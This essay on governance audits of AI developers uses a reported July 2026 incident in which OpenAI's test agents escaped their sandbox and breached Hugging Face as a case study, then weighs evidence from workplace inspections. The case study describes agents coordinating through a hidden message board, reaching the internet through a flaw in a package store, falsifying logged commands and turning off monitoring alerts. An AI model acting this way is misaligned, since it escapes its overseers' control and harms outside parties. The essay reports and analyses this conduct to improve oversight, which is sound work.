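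## The July 2026 OpenAI incident as a test case

OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the public record of the attack is unusually full. OpenAI published a long account, outside researchers published another, and California sued. An outsider can use these documents to try the main steps of a governance audit on a real failure and to see what the public evidence doesn't cover.

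OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells to customers. The other was a research model that it had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on a closed test environment, where the agents (copies of the models that could act on their own) should have had no internet access and no contact with one another.

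Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They had access to an internal store of software packages and discovered that they could use it to leave messages for one another. From 8 July they also used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four of its private code repositories.

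Hugging Face noticed the attack first, contained it, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its own systems, which agents had also broken into. Investigators found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

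OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and later stopped all work with the research model. It has since restricted internet access from its research systems and extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI expects staff to pause work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. In August it was still developing a tool to halt any test across the company. It was also still developing rules on which warnings staff must escalate and who may order a pause.

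### The two August reports

OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports on the same day, 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and worked for METR under contract, so the outside report was a joint one by METR and Redwood.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The company's own account of the causes and repairs | An outside inquiry into the agents' behaviour |
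| Questions | What happened, why the safeguards failed, what to change | Seven agreed questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions |
| Access | Its own staff and systems, with help from advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 records of agents' work, the main message board and conversations with nine researchers |
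| Payment | OpenAI's own work | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Control over publication | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Left for others | A separate review of how staff respond to such incidents | The safeguards, the security damage, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs |

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for answers to the test, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored, because they wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had reached each answer. The difference matters little to a governance auditor, since the agents were cheating in both accounts and nobody stopped them.

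The disagreement about records is more important. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the records, agents had falsified some of the commands shown. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. Both claims may be true if the monitors use a different log, but an auditor planning to rely on OpenAI's logs would have to find out whether they do.

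Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They say they could not rule out that it had misled them. A financial auditor would be unlikely to ask a department under investigation to summarise its own files. Wijk and colleagues also write that METR depends on good relations with developers and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

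According to The Decoder, METR itself had called for broader investigations of such incidents, which would examine whether training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The August inquiry established those facts well, but on governance it showed little beyond that OpenAI had approved restarting its experiments on 7 July. OpenAI's report is more useful on governance because it describes several warnings and what staff did about them.

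### California's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His complaint alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance.

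In a statement on the case, Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He may be right, but press accounts of the complaint mention missed warnings and misleading statements, not interviews or surveys like the Baker Panel's at BP. Missed warnings could result from such a culture or from a badly designed system for passing them on.

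The complaint also says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could easily suggest that they are. An auditor would ask for the list of cases and OpenAI's definition of losing control, because an agent that opened a forbidden file inside the test environment is much less alarming than one that reached another company's servers.

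OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers have disclosed break-ins by their models, but those disclosures don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI mishandled its own warnings. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

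The state wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. An order to change how it tests models would matter far more. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

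### Approval, authority to stop and early warnings

An auditor inside OpenAI would first ask who decided to run the models without their usual safeguards, let many agents share one password for the package store, and start tens of thousands of agents at once. Each decision may have been reasonable by itself. OpenAI's report does not name the people who made these decisions or the person who approved the restart on 7 July. It also does not show whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee considered the test beforehand. The auditor would ask to see the 7 July approval and whatever the approver had read before giving it.

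It is also unclear who could stop the test. On 27 June, after an alert, the on-call staff advised that it could continue, but the report doesn't show whether they could have stopped it if the researchers running it had objected. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end such work, which suggests this was not clear enough before.

Authority is also of limited use without a complete list of what is running. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the research model and closely related models, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. An auditor could have tested in advance whether OpenAI could produce such a list by asking staff to name everywhere a given model was running and comparing their answer with the company's computing records.

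The early warnings are the best-documented part of the story.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not described |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the network; staff traced this to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
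| 5 July | After the package store failed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

OpenAI admits that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. One team had seen it in May, and another had found it in June. OpenAI's staff therefore had much of the information they needed, but it did not reach the people who could have put it together.

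BP's senior managers had a similar problem when the refineries' figures were combined before reaching them. At OpenAI, an auditor would trace who wrote down the May observation, whether they sent it to the security team, and whether anyone there read it. If the on-call staff in June had never seen it, they may have thought they were dealing with something new and minor, but their advice is harder to defend if they had. The public record does not show which is true, and OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of such incidents when it published its report.

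### Authorities, standards and the norm of disclosure

OpenAI's account of its first response mentions contact with Hugging Face, JFrog (which makes the package store's software) and other affected organisations. It doesn't mention contact with any public authority, but OpenAI may still have told one, since reports under the EU's code of practice need not be public.

The code normally allows five days to report a serious security breach, so an auditor would have to establish when that period began. If it began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, a first report was due by 25 July. But by 5 July OpenAI had found that someone had taken control of an internal system. If that was already a serious breach under the code, the report was due by 10 July, a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. It is uncertain whether the code covered either event. The research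 model, which did most of the damage, was not for public use, and the Commission could not yet enforce the underlying rules.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). These demands don't show whom OpenAI was required to tell, so an auditor would have to check the reporting duties in each jurisdiction separately.

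The standard for the test could have come from several documents, including the EU code, OpenAI's own safety framework and the binding agreement under which Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. That agreement required a committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relies on a Politico report. The auditor would need to read the agreement itself to see whether "each model" included a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

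OpenAI's report says that the test environment's controls balanced security against usefulness, based on the company's understanding of the threat at the time. OpenAI seems to have relied on its own judgement to strike that balance. There is no public evidence that anyone outside the company had checked the environment against a written standard before July. California's suit may not settle what the standard should have been, because a judge could decide both claims without choosing a standard.

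The norm of disclosure is easier to assess. By its own account, OpenAI told the victim on the day it discovered its probable involvement and told the public a day later. OpenAI did very well on candour after discovery, but nine days had passed since the break-in began, and Hugging Face had already detected and announced it. Both companies later corrected their public accounts, as Dubach describes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. These open corrections are a good sign, since a company that feared embarrassment could have left its first account unchanged.

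OpenAI's record on the events of May is less clear. On 26 May, agents used exposed passwords to create files and a small program on Hugging Face's site, and OpenAI described this publicly in its August report. As with Google's late disclosure, how bad the delay looks depends on when staff first knew.

### What an audit before July could have found

A reviewer working at AAL-1, the lowest of the proposed assurance levels, could have found some of these weaknesses in the spring. OpenAI had a plan for responding to safety incidents, but it added a procedure for misbehaving models only after the attack. A reviewer reading the earlier plan could have asked what staff should do if an agent escaped its test environment, and who would decide. The reviewer could also have asked which models the company monitored. Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored the written reasoning of agents that helped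 its staff write code, and paid less attention to research tests.

Finding the warnings would have required an AAL-2 audit, with access to incident records and private interviews. An auditor who visited in mid-June could have met the team that had seen the message board, but a visit in April would have found almost nothing because agents did not start writing to the board until May. Since all three warnings came within six weeks, an annual audit could easily have missed them.

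The best opportunity to intervene was in the two days between the discovery on 5 July and the restart. A fixed rule could have required someone outside the research and response teams to approve any restart after agents had taken over an internal system. Even without understanding the software flaw, that person could have asked whether this had happened before, and the answer would have led them back to events in June and perhaps May. OpenAI could still have restarted the tests, but it would have known more of the facts.

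An auditor could also have asked whether anybody had checked that the tasks were possible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way. An auditor could have foreseen that a very persistent agent with an impossible task might try something else, even without predicting an attack on another company.

Other facts are clear only in hindsight. The flaws that let agents out of the test environment in July were previously unknown, so an auditor could not have found them by checking for overdue repairs. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves, or that they would rebuild their message board within days of losing the first one. OpenAI learned that cheating had become more common during the research model's training only after the attack, when it searched old records knowing what to look for.

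Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner. The public evidence supports a position between the two. By 7 July OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents would escape the test environment again, since they had done so in May and had taken over an internal system in June. It had much less reason to expect that 700 of them would attack Hugging Face. The risk of another escape was serious enough on its own to matter in deciding whether to restart the test. Whether OpenAI's conduct was unlawful is a separate question for the court.

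OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The outside investigators did not check this, because planned repairs were beyond their scope. An auditor could check it by running the monitor on the saved records from July and timing how long the on-call staff took to stop the agents, without telling them which alarms were part of the exercise. The test should also include agents that attack the monitor, because, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off.

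## Whether governance audits reduce risk

Even if an audit in the spring of 2026 had found the gaps in OpenAI's incident plan, it would not have helped Hugging Face unless OpenAI had then closed them. The case for governance audits as a way to reduce risk depends on four premises:

1. Weak governance contributes materially to the harm that AI developers might cause.
2. Auditors can find the weakness before the harm happens.
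3. The company, or somebody with power over it, then corrects the weakness.
4. False reassurance and diverted effort don't cancel the benefit.

A hypothetical example shows why the argument needs all four. Suppose developers would otherwise cause 100 serious incidents, and better governance would prevent 50 of them. If auditors find the weakness in time in half of those 50 cases, and companies correct 60% of what the auditors find, audits prevent 15 incidents (50 × 0.5 × 0.6). If audits also cause 5 incidents by giving false reassurance and distracting staff, the net gain is 10. But if companies correct nothing, audits prevent no incidents and still cause 5, however skilled the auditors are.

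This calculation leaves out the possibility that managers who expect an audit will fix faults before the auditor arrives. An audit can therefore reduce risk without finding anything. Nobody knows how large this effect would be in AI.

### How much harm comes from weak governance

A sceptic could agree that AI developers are badly run and still doubt that this matters much. Nobody knows how to make a highly capable model reliably do what its developers intend, so even a well-run company could lose control of one. Competition may push a careful board to release a model it would rather hold back. Governments also decide what developers are liable for, and can speed up a model's release or block it.

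Research on workplace accidents gives the sceptic some support. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found that engineering controls prevent more injuries than other measures, particularly when nobody at the workplace has to decide to use them. For example, a guard built into a saw protects careless workers as well as careful ones. Similarly, a test environment with no physical connection to the internet might protect the public better than a committee that reviews the test. The review also found that changing an organisation or group works better than changing individuals' behaviour, so governance should at least achieve more than telling engineers to be careful.

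But people still have to decide to use technical safeguards. An unknown software flaw let OpenAI's agents out in July, but only after staff had decided to resume the tests. Serious accidents usually have several causes, so audits can be useful even if poor governance isn't the largest one.

Competition doesn't fully determine what AI companies do, as Anthropic's six-week delay in training showed. If state policy is the main danger, an audit of a single company will miss it, but a broader audit of companies, institutions, standards and norms might find it.

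HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in English health care, makes a stronger claim for governance. In *Culture follows structure*, it argues that aviation, nuclear power and rail greatly reduced harm because regulators required formal safety management in which named senior people are accountable. It also argues that staff who keep quiet about dangers are often responding rationally to the organisation they work in. However, aircraft, reactors and signalling equipment also improved in the same decades, so it isn't possible to tell from these industries how much of the reduction in harm came from governance.

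Nobody has measured how much of the risk from AI depends on governance. Mökander and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that empirical research had yet to show whether the proposed ways of governing language models worked, and there have been too few serious incidents since then to settle the question. The premise that governance affects risk is most plausible for harms such as the theft of model weights, where many precautions are well known and the company decides whether to pay for them, and least plausible for technical failures that no board could have foreseen.

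### Finding the weakness in time

AI developers change much faster than most auditors work. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. At OpenAI, the break-in at Hugging Face's servers came only 46 days after the first known sighting of the agents' message board. An auditor who visited on one randomly chosen day a year would have had about a one in eight chance (46/365) of arriving in that period.

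The fault behind a warning often lasts much longer than the warning. Well before OpenAI's agents first escaped, for example, the company probably had no clear rule on who could pause a test. Yearly audits are therefore better for finding missing rules and unclear authority than for catching individual warnings. But an audit in June can only explain an accident that happened in April because a reorganisation in January left nobody in charge of the risk.

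Auditors also lack established criteria. A factory inspector can check a machine against a written rule on safety guards, but an AI auditor has no accepted standard for judging whether 20 people are enough to monitor a developer's agents. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree, and a company could dismiss conclusions it disliked as opinion.

Many governance faults are obvious without a technical standard. If two executives each say that the other has the authority to stop a test, the auditor has found a serious problem. The lack of a standard matters much more when the auditor has to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough. If nobody knows how strong it should be, the auditor should say so rather than pass the company for following its own procedure.

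### The workplace inspection study

Some of the best evidence on whether outside scrutiny leads companies to correct faults comes from inspections of factories and other workplaces. Simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces would be misleading. Inspectors often visit because of an accident or complaint, so those workplaces tend to be more dangerous. Injuries usually fall after an exceptionally bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. And if an inspector makes a company keep better records, its injuries can appear to rise.

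California gave researchers a way around these problems in 1993, when it required its workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, to choose some of its inspections at random (*New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs*, Harvard Business School press release, 2012). *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that Cal/OSHA had picked at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 that it had not, pairing them by industry, region and number of employees. All were single-site companies with at least ten employees in dangerous industries. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because inspections don't change how companies record claims.

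Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs (converted from logarithms to percentages). There was no sign that inspections reduced sales or employment or drove companies out of business.

In written testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team had studied. He compared the design to a clinical trial. Reviewers at the Department of Labor were more cautious and rated the evidence "moderate", because the researchers had to build the comparison group themselves. The regulator had randomly chosen which workplaces to inspect, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from. The rating seems fair. Injuries in the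 two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, but some unmeasured difference could still explain part of the result.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to select workplaces for inspection. The trial covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years than those not selected. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

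*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that the same programme had a larger effect, reducing serious injuries by 9% over five years. The gap may partly come from how the two analyses treat workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later. The researchers registered the plan behind the 3% figure in advance, which makes it harder to suspect them of choosing the most flattering analysis. Johnson, Levine and Toffel also calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most. AI has too few developers for that kind of calculation, but auditors can still spend most of their time on the failures that would do the most damage.

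Other studies have generally found lower risk too, but the size of the reduction varies widely. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury. The reviewers urge caution about this average because the studies varied so much. An earlier review they cite, by Dyreborg and colleagues, found only about 5% lower odds of an accident in the long run where governments enforced safety rules.

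A fall of 3% to 10% is well worth the cost of a federal inspection, which is about $3,400. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose for an AI developer would cost nearly 90 times as much, so it would have to prevent much more harm to be equally good value.

### From enforced inspections to voluntary audits

These studies show that outside scrutiny can make companies safer, but not that voluntary scrutiny does. Levine told Congress that his team had not studied consultations or voluntary programmes. Government inspectors can punish a company, and the company can't end the inspections because it dislikes a report.

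How much a voluntary auditor could achieve depends on why the inspections worked. Levine suggests that companies may have fixed the violations that inspectors found, learned from what the inspectors told them, or become more aware of danger. A voluntary auditor could do nearly as well as the inspectors if companies mostly needed information, but would achieve much less if they mostly feared punishment. Schubert and colleagues report evidence for both explanations. Inspections that came with orders or high penalties tended to work better, whereas low penalties did little. But in one American study, lower death rates were associated with more inspections and advisory visits, not with higher average penalties.

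The safety records of companies that volunteer can also be misleading. Members of a voluntary programme run by the federal safety agency had injury rates far below their industries' averages, but Levine points out that a company needed a below-average rate to join. Suppose that 100 average companies adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Two years later, 30 of them have fewer injuries by chance. Only those 30 can join, so every member will seem to have improved because of the programme.

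Better studies of voluntary schemes have mixed but fairly encouraging results. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a safety standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001, deals with how a company manages risk. Workplaces that sought a certificate already had fewer injuries than similar ones. It estimates that certification then reduced cases of injury and illness by another 20%. Some of these workplaces may have sought certification just as new managers began to take safety seriously, in which case some of the reduction would be due to the managers rather than to certification.

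*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) found a smaller benefit. It followed 1,680 companies in a scheme run by Ontario's public workplace insurer, which gives companies a rebate on their premiums for adopting safety measures. Overall, there was no clear fall in injuries that kept people off work. Excluding COVID-19 claims, these injuries fell by 9% among companies that joined in the first few months and by 11% among those that joined the following year. Manufacturers improved most, while construction and health-care companies showed no clear benefit. Companies that volunteer can evidently improve, particularly with a financial reward, though chemical companies in Responsible Care did no better than those outside it.

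Even the best of these results concern common injuries, which can be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, as they were at BP. Suppose that each of nine AI developers has a one in 20 chance of a catastrophic failure every year, and that audits reduce this chance by a tenth. The nine would average one failure about every 2.2 years without audits, and audits would prevent about one failure every 22 years. That could save many lives, but a researcher comparing accident rates would be very unlikely to detect the difference.

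### What happens to recommendations

Companies can fix the problems an auditor records without making anyone safer. In the podcast *Do audits improve the safety of work?*, the safety researcher Ben Hutchinson discusses a study of 327 corrective actions that followed safety audits, in which he found only a weak connection between the audits and physical improvements in safety. For example, if an auditor reports that a factory's emergency plan is out of date, the factory might update the plan and close the finding without anyone checking whether the alarm works.

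The same thing could easily happen at an AI developer. If an auditor found that staff didn't know who could stop a dangerous test, the company might add a name to the organisation chart. A better auditor would return without much notice, ask the person on call to stop a harmless practice test, and time how long it took. The share of recommendations a company has carried out is a poor measure of progress unless someone checks what each one changed.

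A company may also correct problems only in the part that the auditor visited. Schubert and colleagues cite research showing that an inspection at one of a company's sites doesn't necessarily improve safety at the others. An AI developer could respond to an audit of its product releases by tightening those releases without changing its research tests.

The evidence from hospitals is also mixed. According to *Do audits work to improve hospital care?*, a summary of a research review, audits started by outsiders make staff more aware of problems, but the effect doesn't last long. Lasting change is more likely when staff start the audit themselves. California's inspections had a much longer-lasting effect, perhaps because the inspectors could impose penalties.

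Audit findings sometimes never reach the people who could act on them. Burch, writing in *The Spectator* about a *Sunday Times* investigation, says that the people who write England's national clinical audits are not allowed to make recommendations to the hospitals where they find problems. NHS England, the health-service body that pays for the audits, reportedly also bars them from contacting the media. If this is right, an auditor could know about a serious fault at a hospital and be forbidden to discuss it with the hospital. AI developers' control over what evaluators publish is less damaging in one respect, because the developer at least learns what the evaluator found.

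### Comfort instead of control

The most influential criticism of auditing came from Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing mainly about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then produces the records that auditors need. Everybody may feel reassured although nobody has looked closely at the work. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people tend to blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits.

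A governance audit of an AI developer could fit this description well. An auditor who doesn't understand how the company trains its models could still confirm that a committee met every month and kept minutes. Brundage and colleagues strongly favour audits but worry that the ones they propose could become a "checkbox exercise".

In a 1977 paper on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many rules and departments because outsiders expect them to. When the rules get in the way of the work, staff may quietly carry on as before. This separation of formal rules from daily work, known as decoupling, can happen without anyone lying. A developer's lawyers might write a release procedure to satisfy regulators, while its engineers sincerely believe that it doesn't apply to them.

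Some evidence suggests that formal safety systems are often more than symbolic. Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces, some with certified safety systems and some without. Certified workplaces reported more paperwork and procedures, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, but also more practical safety work. However, workplaces may exaggerate in a survey, and careful ones may be more likely to seek certification. Viswanathan and colleagues' estimate of a 20% fall in injuries is stronger evidence because it comes from injury data, though it depends on how well they matched the workplaces.

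Power's criticism also applies much less to an auditor who checks the work itself, as the Baker Panel's consultants did when they read BP's pressure logs. Such checks need technical experts, so an audit team of only lawyers and accountants would probably provide the comfort Power warned about.

Whether false reassurance does harm depends largely on what people do after reading the audit report. In the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary developers, 300 have a serious weakness and a weak audit finds 120 of them. Suppose that, without any audits, a regulator inspecting all 1,000 would have found 150. If the regulator now saves money by inspecting only the companies that auditors criticise, it can find at most 120, so the audits leave the country worse off even though all 120 findings are correct. If the regulator keeps inspecting every company and still finds half of the weaknesses that auditors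 miss, the audits and inspections together find 210.

An audit also takes time from people who could be making models safer. If a developer has 50 safety researchers and each spends one day a week answering auditors' questions, it loses the work of ten researchers. Auditors could reduce this loss by taking records directly from the company's systems, sharing evidence with one another, and telling the company which of its own checks are useless. Some time will still be lost, so the audit is worthwhile only if it finds something that ten more researchers would have missed or lacked the authority to fix.

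### Who acts on findings about the landscape

A company's board can order its managers to correct a fault that an audit finds, but the wider landscape of institutions, standards and norms has no board or chief executive to act on the findings. Some of the most important findings may concern gaps between institutions, and each institution can truthfully say that closing the gap isn't its job.

Anyone who examines only one company or one authority can miss such findings. Schubert and colleagues cite a study of companies that had broken safety rules in one American state and later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. The first state's regulator could reasonably have thought its enforcement had succeeded. An AI developer facing strict rules in California might similarly move its riskiest work elsewhere, and only someone who compared both places would notice.

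German workplace safety is another example. The number of state labour inspectors fell from 3,600 in 1991 to 2,257 in 2023, and their annual inspections fell 79%, from 624,014 to 133,564. Auditing one factory would not reveal this decline, and the factory's managers could not reverse it. Government officials can hire more inspectors, so the finding has to reach them.

| Recipient | What they can do | Main limit |
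|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Create a duty, give a regulator money or powers, require audits | They act slowly and may lose interest before passing a law |
| Regulators | Investigate, order changes, impose fines | They can't act outside their mandate, and the finding may be about them |
| Insurers | Raise prices, refuse cover, demand an audit first | They care mainly about losses they might have to pay |
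| Investors | Vote against directors, withhold money, sell shares | They may profit from the risk, and small investors have little influence |
| The public | Vote, complain, stop using a product, sue over harm | They need published findings that they can understand |

Suppose a landscape audit finds that nobody measures how badly the country would suffer if its main AI services failed at the same time. An energy regulator could test the power supply to data centres, but probably couldn't order hospitals to keep staff who can work without AI. An insurer that covers hospitals against interruptions in service could charge less to those that practise working without AI, much as Ontario's insurer rewards safety measures. Investors in the AI developers would have little reason to act, because dependence on AI means steady sales. Only the legislature could make one body responsible for measuring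 the danger across the whole economy.

Governments can also strengthen the other recipients of audits. Brundage and colleagues want them to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks. An insurer that has excluded those risks has no reason to read an audit of them. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. A government that buys a lot of AI could do this before it has a new regulator.

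A landscape auditor should therefore address each recommendation to a particular institution that has the power to carry it out. Advice addressed to "policymakers" lets each of them wait for somebody else to act. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order changes, so the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply to its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them. A legislature that commissioned a landscape audit could place the same duty on the bodies the auditors named, and publish the replies. It would have to answer the remaining recommendations itself, because no existing institution would have the legal power to carry them out.
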